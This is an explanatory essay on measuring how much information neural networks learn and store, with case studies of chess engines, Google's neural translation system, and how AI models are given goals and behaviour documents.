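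More recent work estimates capacity directly. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John X. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on random strings and estimated that the models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the estimate only slightly. If the figure holds for much larger models, a trillion-parameter model could store about 3.6 trillion bits of such data. That is less than half the space its weights take up on disk, but equivalent to hundreds of thousands of books.

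### Training in a random subspace

Capacity is an upper limit on what a network uses. To find out how many adjustable numbers a task needs, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained networks while allowing the weights to vary in only a few directions. They set

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ is the list of all D weights, θ₀ their random starting values, P a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z a list of d numbers. Training adjusts only z. A computer can regenerate θ₀ and P from a random seed, so the d numbers in z are enough to store the result. The *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest d at which training succeeds.

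Suppose a problem has 1,000 adjustable numbers, and the first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These are ten conditions, so the solutions form a flat set with 990 dimensions. A random ten-dimensional subspace will almost certainly meet this set and a nine-dimensional one will almost certainly miss it, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

For real tasks, Li and colleagues counted training as successful if the network reached 90 per cent of the performance of a normally trained one. MNIST, in the table below, is a set of images of handwritten digits.

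| Task | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| Playing the video game Pong from the screen | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
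| MNIST with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| ImageNet | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

Learning the true labels of MNIST required less than half a per cent of the fully connected network's dimensions. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 20 such networks of different widths and depths. The largest had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Almost every parameter beyond the first thousand or so just added another direction in which the solution could vary freely.

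The architecture also contains information about the task. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, which suits pictures because neighbouring pixels are related. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way, the convolutional network's intrinsic dimension rose from 290 to 1,400. The fully connected network's stayed at 750 because that network makes no use of pixel order.

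Intrinsic dimension gives an upper bound on description length, but this bound can be loose. Fitting 50,000 random labels took 190,000 numbers, or about 6 million bits at 32 bits per number, but the labels contain only 166,000 bits of information. The bound was therefore more than 35 times the information in the labels. The bound for the true labels, 750 numbers or 24,000 bits, may be similarly loose.

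The accuracy required for success was also low, at 90 per cent on MNIST, which is a poor score for that dataset, and about 50 per cent on CIFAR-10. Fully matching a well-tuned network can take nearly as many dimensions as the network has parameters. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) defines the concept more rigorously and notes that the measured value still depends on the tolerance and the training method. The dimension can be very small for tasks with a short exact description. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained to satisfy a physical equation reached the same error in ten random dimensions as in the full space, although training took longer.

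### Compressing the data while learning

A third way of measuring what a network has learned does not involve describing its weights. Suppose that two people have the same images and the same training code, and one wants to send the other the labels. The sender encodes the first few labels without any model. Both then train a network on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next batch, and so on. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the full message takes

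L = −Σ log₂ p(yₜ | xₜ, and all earlier examples),

where xₜ is an image and yₜ its label. The receiver can always repeat the training on the labels received so far, so the sender never has to transmit any weights.

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier used this method on the 60,000 training labels of MNIST. The labels take about 199,000 bits without a model, but took only about 4,100 with a network that learned as it went. For CIFAR-10, the total fell from 166,000 bits to about 45,000. These figures leave out the training code, but they include everything the networks had to learn from the labels. The method would save nothing on random labels, because training on earlier labels would not help predict later ones.

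We can do a similar calculation for microgpt, which sees a new name at every step. Encoding a symbol takes 4.75 bits if all 27 symbols are treated as equally likely. Karpathy's run ended at about 3.4 bits per symbol. With about seven symbols per name, the 1,000 names would need about 34,000 bits without a model, and learning saved at most 10,000 of them. Transmitting the finished weights would have taken 270,000 bits. For a dataset this small, the weights are a very inefficient way to record what the model learned.

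Online coding measures the data and the learner together, so a slow learner produces a long message even if the final rule is simple. It also combines what the network learned with what it failed to predict. Epiplexity, the length of the best model under a time limit, separates the two.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes some of a trained network's weights, usually the smallest, and then retrains the rest. In the small networks studied in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, pruned versions often reached a low error with fewer parameters than training in a random subspace needed. This makes sense because pruning selects which weights to keep after training has found a solution. But storing a pruned network also requires recording the positions of the remaining weights, which the parameter count leaves out.

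In distillation, a small network learns from the outputs of a large one. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers, along with several smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek made these by further training existing models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. R1 solved 97.3 per cent of MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Distilled models with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters solved 94.3, 92.8 and 83.9 per cent. On the harder AIME problems of 2024, R1 solved 79.8 per cent, and the same three models solved 72.6, 55.5 and 28.9 per cent.

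R1's score on MATH-500 therefore requires far fewer than 671 billion parameters. R1 may still need most of its weights, because it also has to answer questions about law, write in many languages and recall obscure facts, and neither test measures these abilities. The small models also look better on the easier test than on the harder one.

Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that nobody could readily compress networks trained on ImageNet to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. That limit applied to the methods of the time. Like the trained adders, these networks may be more compressible than anyone has yet shown.

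### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, improved a language model's arithmetic reasoning by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 7.6 billion parameters and had already been through ordinary training. The researchers left its weights fixed and added a correction to its weight matrices:

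W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and pick out the two directions in which it acts most strongly. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which different parts of the model share. The 13 numbers therefore adjust how strongly the model uses directions it already has.

The training rewarded correct answers to GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. According to the paper's text, accuracy on separate test problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent with 13 parameters, and to 95 per cent with 120. Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, reached only 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120.

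The size of this gain is uncertain. Another table in the same paper, for models trained on a harder set of problems, gives GSM8K scores of 88.2 per cent for the untrained model and 91.8 for the version with 13 trained parameters, a gain of 3.6 points. The untrained scores in the table come from another group's paper, so differences in testing may explain part of the gap. The gains on harder tests are larger. The average score over six sets of problems rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 when all 7.6 billion were trained.

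Morris and colleagues suggest that training on rewards works with so few parameters because rewards contain little besides the useful signal. A worked solution includes choices of wording that don't affect the answer, and a model trained to imitate it has to fit those too. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit. With four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and three passes through the set, the model received at most 90,000 bits of reward.

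They explain the overall result by proposing that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Several findings fit this. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance, and very small updates hardly helped small models. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models of the same size, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in its earlier training. All the tests were in mathematics, so other skills may need larger updates.

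Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) reported a similar result earlier, in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They used Li's random subspaces on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. With 200 trained parameters, RoBERTa reached 90 per cent of its full performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same. About two thirds of the pairs in that test do, so a model that always answered yes would achieve most of that score. They also found that larger models tended to need fewer dimensions, and that earlier training on text lowered the number.

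None of these figures measures how much information a capability takes up. Write K(f | M) for the length of the shortest program that produces a skill f when the trained model M is available for free. Morris and colleagues showed that for word problems this is at most 208 bits plus the code that applies the correction. The cost of the skill from scratch obeys

K(f) ≤ K(M) + K(f | M) + c,

and at 16 bits per parameter the only obvious bound on K(M) is about 122 billion bits. The true cost of the skill could be far lower, because most of M probably has nothing to do with arithmetic. The 13 numbers are short for the same reason as the call `sorted(x)` in Python.

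DeepSeek's distilled models started as trained language models, so the 800,000 examples used to distil them partly redirected abilities they already had. But the smallest model solves 84 per cent of MATH-500 with 1.5 billion parameters, which shows that a network of that size is enough for that score, however it acquired its skills.

### Whether training favours simple functions

A large network that could memorise its data often learns a rule that works on new data. One explanation is that training favours simple functions even when the network could represent complicated ones. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues tested this on functions that turn seven bits into one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, and nearly all of them have no pattern. When the researchers set a network's weights at random, simple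 functions came up far more often than they would if all functions were equally likely. These frequencies, combined with how well each function fitted the training data, accurately predicted what gradient training would find. When the researchers chose starting weights that made the network's behaviour chaotic, the preference for simple functions weakened and the network did worse on new inputs.

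The redundancy that Li and colleagues measured may explain this. If a function depends on only a few features of the weights, the rest can vary without changing it, so a large share of all weight settings produce it. Li and colleagues caution that they measured the dimension of the solution set, not its volume, so the link is plausible but unproven.

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) prove a theorem about data generated by short programs that use loops, simple conditions and basic arithmetic. For each program, they construct a network that gives the same outputs for all inputs up to a chosen limit N. A network without loops has to repeat the same block of weights for every pass through a program's loop, so it can be very large. It still has a short description, because the block can be written once with the number of repetitions.

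The theorem concerns the network with the shortest description among all those that fit the training examples perfectly. The proof has three steps:

1. There are at most about 2ˢ networks with descriptions of up to s bits.
2. A network that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ.
3. Once n is somewhat larger than s/ε, it is unlikely that any of the 2ˢ networks fits all the examples while being wrong that often.

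For a program with L statements and V variables, whose values never exceed B, the expected error after n training examples is at most a constant times L³V² ln B / n. One example is telling primes from other numbers up to N, where the bound is proportional to ln N / n. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" is right most of the time. For the bound to guarantee a clearly lower error than that, n must be well above (ln N)², which is about 190 for numbers up to a million, before counting the theorem's constants.

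The theorem shows that a network of any size can learn from few examples if the learning method selects the shortest description. Gradient training does not search for it, and no known practical method would find it. The theorem therefore supports a link between simplicity and success on new data, but it doesn't show that real training uses that link.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that neural networks do not have a simple class of models, even if we count only the functions that training effectively reaches. In the random-label experiments, training fits the labels almost perfectly, which it could not do if it reached only simple functions. This rules out simplicity as a fixed limit on what networks learn. It does not refute Mingard's account, in which training tends to find simpler functions among those that fit the data, because no simple function fits random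 labels.

It is harder to know how far that preference extends, because nobody can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of the function a large language model has learned. The direct tests therefore use tiny functions and stand-ins for complexity, such as the size of the table of outputs after standard compression. The simplest function that fits the data may also be the wrong one if the data omit some cases, such as the longer lists on which many of Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks failed.

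## The same task built both ways: chess and translation

The rules of chess fit on a few pages and define exactly what counts as a win, and programmers have used them as a specification for more than seventy years. They have written chess programs by hand, trained them from nothing and combined the two methods, in sizes from 672 bytes to 18 terabytes. Nobody can write a full specification for translation, so people who build translation systems use examples instead.

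Players measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 means 91 per cent. Ratings from separate groups of players are not comparable, so it is hard to put all chess programs on one scale.

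### Searching ahead and judging positions

Nearly every chess program has an evaluation function e, which estimates how good a position is for the player about to move, and a search, which looks at what could happen next. In the simplest form, the value of a position s after searching d moves ahead is

V₀(s) = e(s), V_d(s) = max over legal moves m of −V_{d−1}(s after m).

The minus sign is there because a good position for one player is bad for the other. A search that reaches the end of every game needs no evaluation function, but it would never finish in practice. With a perfect evaluation function, looking one move ahead would be enough. Practical programs fall in between, and their designers can use more search to make up for a weaker evaluation, or a better evaluation to make up for less search.

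A little extra code can also make the search much faster. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means examining 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, positions. But once the program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. This rule, called alpha-beta pruning, takes a few lines of code and never changes the value the search finds. If the program tries the best moves first, it examines only about 3 million positions.

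### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described it in a 2002 paper. During the match, its 480 custom chips examined an average of 126 million positions a second. The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, and the team set most of their values by hand. Much of this function was wired into the chips, so counting lines of source code would leave it out, even if IBM had published the code.

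AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. David Silver and colleagues gave it the rules but no human games and no advice about what makes a position good. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a search of 800 simulations, guided by the network, and the search produces better move probabilities, π.
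2. The game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖², where the last term discourages large weights.

The network thus learns to predict what the search finds, which makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games, generated by 5,000 of Google's custom chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, a leading hand-written program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

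DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code, but it published a Python outline of a few hundred lines. The network has about 24 million parameters, judging by the published architecture. AlphaZero needed far more computation than Stockfish, even though it examined only some 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 60 million. The network applies its filters at all 64 squares, so each evaluation takes about 1.5 billion multiplications. At 60,000 positions a second, that comes to some 90 trillion multiplications a second. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, which together go through about 100 billion clock cycles a second.

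### Stockfish before and after its network

AlphaZero scored 57 per cent in that match, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points. Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, still had a hand-written evaluation, and its developers rated it 150 points above the version that had lost. These figures suggest that Stockfish 11 was stronger than the AlphaZero of 2017, although combining ratings from different conditions is risky. Trained programs had also improved, and that spring Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, beat Stockfish in the final of a major engine championship.

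In August 2020 Stockfish added a small neural network that could evaluate positions in place of its hand-written evaluation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that both evaluations give each position a value, which the same search uses to find the best move. The hand-written evaluation computes the value from chess concepts that experts chose and then tuned through large numbers of test games. The network computes it from basic inputs and was trained on evaluations of millions of positions, produced by searches of moderate depth.

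NNUE, or "efficiently updatable neural network", came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. In the version used at first, each input represents one combination of a king's square, another piece and that piece's square. There are about 41,000 inputs with 256 weights each, making 10.5 million parameters. The first layer adds up the weights of the inputs that apply to a position. Most moves change only two or three inputs, so the program subtracts the weights of the inputs that no longer apply and adds those of the new ones instead of recalculating the whole sum. The remaining layers need only about 17,000 multiplications, nearly a hundred thousand times fewer than AlphaZero's network.

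The program typically examined about half as many positions a second with the network as without it, but played much better. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reported a gain over version 11 that corresponds to an expected score of 68 per cent. According to Stockfish's developers, version 12 typically won at least ten times more game pairs than it lost. In a game pair, two programs play the same opening twice, swapping colours. Part of the gain came from retuning the rest of the program to suit the network.

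The hand-written evaluation stayed in the program for five releases before the developers removed it. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* describes it as probably the best of its class but no longer important for the engine's strength. The evaluation made up roughly a quarter of the code. Stockfish has on the order of ten thousand lines, so at 280 bits a line the evaluation took up perhaps 700,000 bits. The first network, at 16 bits per parameter, takes up about 168 million bits, roughly 240 times as many.

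The network also depends on the program that it partly replaced. Its first training data came from Stockfish's searches, which used the hand-written evaluation, so people's chess knowledge reached the network through the scores it learned to predict. The network in the current version, Stockfish 19, learned from hundreds of billions of positions that Stockfish's developers had rescored with a strong Leela network.

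### The strongest engines now

Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18, which was up to 46 points stronger than version 17. Its developers say it consistently wins engine championships. On the fastest hardware, version 18 could search more than 500 million positions a second, about four times as many as Deep Blue. Even on old or low-end hardware it is stronger than any human.

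Some of these gains came with a smaller program. By version 17, Stockfish's main network had about 70 million parameters, and a second, much smaller network handled positions that were easy to decide. The developers had added the second network in version 16.1, the first release without the hand-written evaluation. Version 19 dropped the second network, and play improved in the positions that network had handled badly. The program file also shrank, because the developers removed redundant inputs from the main network while adding new ones for pairs of pawns.

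Better evaluation and search can also reduce the computing time a chess engine needs. Stockfish's developers report that version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality.

Chess may also limit how much a better program can gain. Strong engines draw most games from the normal starting position, so testers often use unbalanced openings to find out which engine is stronger. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, an engine that already draws against every opponent cannot improve its results from the normal position much, however large it becomes.

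### A player that does not search

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network could play chess without looking ahead. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from ten million Lichess games. This analysis produced about 15 billion examples and would have taken one processor 24 years. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. To play, the program runs the network once for every legal move and chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

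Its rating for fast games on Lichess was 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. This gap of almost 600 points shows how much a rating depends on the opponents. In the researchers' own tournament, increasing the model's size 30 times, from 9 million to 270 million parameters, raised its rating by about 300 points, from roughly 2,000 to 2,300.

Search added more than that in the same tests, where AlphaZero's network gained several hundred points when it ran 400 simulations instead of choosing moves without search. The 270-million-parameter network also remained clearly weaker than its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move. When it was winning easily, it sometimes switched aimlessly between moves that all looked good, so the researchers let Stockfish choose when the top five moves all seemed certain to win.

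Playing without search did not save computation either. Each position takes about 80 tokens to represent, so choosing among 30 moves needs some 600 billion multiplications. A processor core can do at most about ten billion in 50 milliseconds, so the network did dozens of times more arithmetic than the search it imitated. Later in 2024, in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers matched the network's strength with about a thirtieth of the computation by using a better representation of the board.

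### Endgame tables and very small programs

For positions with few pieces, programmers have stored the result of every possible position. The method works backwards:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player who is to move.
2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent.
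4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. All remaining positions are draws.

A basic program for generating chess endgame tables fits on a page or two, and a practical one takes a few thousand lines. The seven-piece Syzygy tables, completed in 2018, cover about 424 trillion positions and take up 18 terabytes after compression, or a third of a bit per position. Since the generator can reproduce them, their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. They also contain knowledge that no person has, because some seven-piece endings take hundreds of moves to win against the best defence.

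At the other extreme, *1K ZX Chess*, a 1982 program for a home computer with one kilobyte of memory, is 672 bytes long. To fit, it leaves out castling, promotion and en passant, so it does not fully meet the specification. Sunfish, which is 131 lines of Python excluding comments, is rated above 2,000 on Lichess and plays better than most club players. It evaluates positions with a table of about 400 numbers, which give the value of each type of piece on each square. The best engines whose compressed source fits into 4,096 bytes are rated around 3,000 on lists that rank chess programs.

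FIDE, the international chess federation, and Google ran a Kaggle contest from November 2024 to February 2025 for chess programs under tight limits. Each entry could use at most 5 mebibytes of memory and one processor core, and its code and network together had to compress to 64 kibibytes or less. That is about 524,000 bits, while Stockfish's first network alone needs about 320 times as many. Several leading entrants shrank existing open-source engines and gave them tiny networks. The entries played only each other, so their ranking does not show how much the limits weakened them.

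| System | Code | Stored values | Work during play | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunfish | 131 lines | about 400 | thousands of positions a second | above 2,000 on Lichess |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | unpublished, partly in chips | about 8,000 patterns | 126 million positions a second | beat Kasparov |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | outline of a few hundred lines | about 24 million | 60,000 positions a second | about 50 points above Stockfish 8 |
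| Stockfish 11, 2020 | about 10,000 lines | hand-tuned, no network | millions of positions a second | 150 points above Stockfish 8 |
| Stockfish 12, 2020 | about 10,000 lines | 10.5 million | about half as many positions | 130 points above Stockfish 11 |
| Player without search, 2024 | unlike the others, no search code | 270 million | 30 or so runs of the network | 2,895 against humans, 2,299 against programs |
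| Seven-piece tables | a few thousand lines to generate | 18 terabytes | one look-up | perfect, with up to seven pieces |

A chess program of a few kilobytes can beat nearly all human players if it can search. Increasing its size improves its play by less and less, and the gain depends on what the added bits store. The player without search has about 26 times as many parameters as Stockfish 12 but is much weaker. The endgame tables are larger than everything else combined but don't help in the opening.

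### What else changed along with the method

Most of these systems differ in more than how people built them. Deep Blue came twenty years before AlphaZero, when the chips AlphaZero used did not yet exist. AlphaZero ran on hardware made for neural networks, while its opponent ran on ordinary processors. DeepMind also had far more computing power for training than any hobbyist. Any of these differences could explain why one system is stronger than another.

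Stockfish 12 allows the best comparison because its users could switch between the hand-written evaluation and the network, with the search, computer and development team unchanged. The network was clearly stronger. Developers had worked on the hand-written evaluation for more than a decade, but they stopped trying to improve it soon after that release, so nobody knows how strong it could have become. The hand-written evaluation also involved some learning from data, because people chose its concepts but tuned its numbers through test games. Nobody has written an evaluation by hand that is as strong as the network, so the length of such an evaluation is unknown.

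Stockfish 11 is an explicit program that plays chess well. It is a counterexample to an article about machine learning and software from the publisher O'Reilly, which lists chess among the games for which such a program is very hard to write. People could write Stockfish 11 because they could test every change automatically, by having the old and new versions play thousands of games. Translation has no equally reliable test.

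### Examples instead of a specification

A sentence can have many good translations, and a translator chooses among them by context, tone and knowledge of the world. In *Creating Software with Machine Learning*, a lecture published by Stevens Institute of Technology, Peter Norvig (2017), then a director of research at Google, considered the smaller problem of how a program could tell whether "bank" in a sentence means a riverbank or a place for money. It seemed hopeless to him to write down the relevant facts about grammar, rivers and finance for this and every other ambiguous word.

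His alternative puts the words from each sense's dictionary definition into a separate bag. For each new sentence, the program works out which bag the words are more likely to have come from, then adds them to that bag. With a million words of text, four versions of this method were right in 80 to 85 per cent of cases. With up to a billion words, accuracy rose towards what Norvig thought was a limit of 95 to 97 per cent, and the differences between the versions mattered less than the amount of text. The extra text made the table of counts larger but required no more code.

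Google applied the same idea to whole sentences when it moved its translation service to neural networks. Schuster (2017), in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, describes the old system as many pieces that engineers had optimised somewhat independently. The new one was a single network trained end to end. A training run used about 100 graphics processors for a week and about 300 million sentence pairs. Translation into English from Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish improved by 0.6 to 1.5 points on a quality scale from 0 to 6.

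The network also learned unwanted behaviour from its examples. Schuster reports that it translated "5 days ago" into Korean as "six days ago" and "xxx" into Chinese as "Oxford dictionary", and that it began many translations of sentences about news with "Reuters". A hand-written translation program probably wouldn't have added a news agency's name to the start of a sentence. The network presumably did so because many of the news texts it had learned from began that way.

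The number that training optimised did not fully measure the goal either. Researchers compared systems by BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. Schuster points out that BLEU gives every word the same weight, though "president" usually matters more than "the". Google had also tried using rewards to train directly for better scores, but people saw no difference in the results.

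### From 500,000 lines to 500

The best-known figure about this change is that 500 lines of code replaced 500,000. O'Reilly attributes it to Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, but does not explain what Dean counted and calls lines of code a questionable metric. Schuster, who worked on the new system, confirms that one network replaced many parts but gives no line counts. Norvig does not mention the figure in his lecture. A thousandfold reduction is believable for the code that defines the model, but the evidence for it is anecdotal.

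Even if the figures are exact, the 500 lines contain almost nothing about translation and are not a complete translator. Schuster reports that other teams at Google used the same codebase to answer questions, summarise texts and model dialogue. To make one model translate between several languages, his team added a marker for the target language to the start of each sentence and left the architecture unchanged. A model trained only on English–Spanish and Portuguese–English examples could also translate from Portuguese into Spanish, with a BLEU score of 23.

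The network's information about languages is stored in its weights. Later research at Google reports about 278 million parameters for a network of this design, or 8.9 billion bits at 32 bits each. By the same rough measure as before, the 500,000 lines of code it replaced take about 140 million bits. The network is therefore about 60 times as large as the old code, even though the new code is a thousand times shorter.

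That comparison is unfair to the network, because the old system had also learned from data. Dean (2026) recalled in *Google Translate is turning 20!* that the first version, in 2006, used what was then the largest 5-gram language model, a table of how often sequences of up to five words occur. Google reported in 2007 that such tables could hold up to 300 billion sequences. The network may therefore contain much less learned data than the system it replaced. The half million lines were largely code for building and using statistics, so the famous figure compares two trained systems and provides little evidence about hand-written translation.

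The short code also depends on long code elsewhere. A few lines can define a network in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, because the library computes the gradients and runs the calculations on many kinds of processor. TensorFlow itself has more than a million lines. Dean (2022) calls such frameworks critical enablers in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*. Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* says that Google also needed its own chips to translate fast enough. According to Schuster, better algorithms and hardware cut the time per sentence from 10 seconds to 0.2 within two months.

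Dean adds that Google has since improved the service with its Gemini models. Anyone can now get a translation from a general language model with a one-sentence request. This requires no code written specifically for translation, but the networks that perform the task have grown.

### The code around a deployed model

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes the parts of a working system that a line count of the model leaves out. Its diagram shows the machine-learning code as a small box among much larger ones for collecting and checking data, extracting features, managing machines, serving results and monitoring. They wrote that a mature system might end up with at most 5 per cent machine-learning code and at least 95 per cent "glue code", which connects general-purpose packages to everything else. These figures were an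 estimate from experience, though people often quote them as a measurement, and the sizes of the boxes do not come from data either.

Sculley and colleagues also argued that a learned component can make the surrounding code harder to separate into parts, because changing one input can affect how the model uses all the others. Similarly, Norvig argued that an engineer can find a fault in an ordinary program by looking for the module that receives good data and passes on bad data, but a trained network has no such module. Engineers therefore need more code to test and monitor the network as a whole.

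Nadia Nahar and colleagues (2023) searched more than half a million machine-learning projects on GitHub, found only 262 that were products for end users, and studied 30 of them closely. The code for the models was often poorly separated from the rest, so any estimate of its share is uncertain. Many of these products also lacked automated pipelines and monitoring, so the large boxes in Sculley's diagram may be typical of Google rather than of all software that contains a model.

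Stockfish's network replaced a quarter of its code, and most of the rest, including the search, is still necessary. Most cases are less clear. Programs that run language models, for example, differ more in length. Karpathy's *llama2.c* (2023) runs a small Llama 2 model in about 700 lines of C, while vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, has hundreds of thousands of lines. vLLM supports many more models and kinds of hardware, and much of its code shares memory and processors among many simultaneous users.

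Accounts of neural networks replacing code also come mainly from people for whom the change worked. In *Deep Learning is Eating Software*, Warden (2017) wrote as a Google engineer that he saw this happen every day across hundreds of projects, though he could name only the few that the company had made public. O'Reilly's counterexample is billing, which is easy to program with a few business rules, while suitable training data would be hard to collect.

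## How AI systems are given goals, and whether short statements are enough

Developers train language models with formulas that fit on one line, and some of them also publish long documents about how the models should behave. A model first learns to predict text. If the training text consists of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, training lowers

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

which is the same kind of prediction error as in the minGPT sorter. Later stages often reward answers that a program can verify. The model writes an answer y to a problem q, and training raises

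J(θ) = E[V(q, y)],

where V is 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over problems and over the answers the model might write. In a common version, the model answers each problem several times. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The formula ignores how the model reached an answer.

Each formula takes a line or two of code, perhaps 500 bits, but depends on far more material outside that code. The first needs trillions of tokens of text, and the second needs a set of problems with stored answers or tests.

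The formulas also differ from what developers want. CSET distinguishes the ideal specification, which is what the designer wants, from the design specification, which is the objective built into the system. For example, a designer may want a robot to move a mug without breaking anything, but the design specification might reward the robot for keeping its distance from objects and penalise it for slowness. Predicting the next word is likewise a substitute for responding sensibly to any prompt, which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

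### A short goal that a reward cannot express

An agent that acts over many steps usually receives a reward r after each one. Its objective, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, explain, is typically to maximise total reward over time:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the standard form, called a Markov reward, each reward depends only on the current situation and not on what happened earlier. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recount a 2021 theorem that some ways of dividing behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable have no Markov reward that ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

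Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, whatever it does, and presses a left or right button in each. It behaves acceptably if it always presses the same button in both rooms. If the reward depends only on the current room and button, the total is one amount for the agent's choice in room 1 plus another for its choice in room 2. For left–left to beat left–right, pressing left in room 2 must earn more than pressing right, but for right–right to beat right–left, it must earn less. No reward of this form can therefore express the goal, although the goal takes one short sentence to state. A reward that also depends on the previous button can express it, so the limit comes from what the reward is allowed to depend on, much as a restricted programming language can rule out short programs.

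### How long the behaviour documents are

OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, announced in *Introducing the Model Spec*, and a longer version in February 2025. The Verge gave the lengths as about 10 and 63 pages. Anthropic's own document, which it calls a constitution, grew from 2,700 words in 2023 to 23,000 in January 2026, according to Computerworld's *Anthropic's Claude AI gets a new constitution embedding safety and ethics*.

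| Document | Date | Pages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | 2023 | – | 2,700 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, first draft | May 2024 | about 10 | roughly 3,500 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, second version | February 2025 | 63 | roughly 22,000 |
| Anthropic's constitution | January 2026 | 84 | 23,000 |

The word counts for the Model Spec are estimates that assume 350 words per page. Claude's new constitution is over 35,000 tokens long (Willison 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). At 8 bits per character, it takes about 1.1 million bits, about five times as many as the source code of timsort. The weights of Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter model, take about seven million times as many bits as the constitution.

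Much of the length of OpenAI's Model Spec comes from conflicts and exceptions. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an order of priority in which the company's instructions rank above developers' instructions, which rank above users'. Most of the rest consists of defaults that developers and users can change. In one of the document's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, while the disapproved one starts with ethical questions. The instruction "be helpful" would not settle which answer OpenAI wants.

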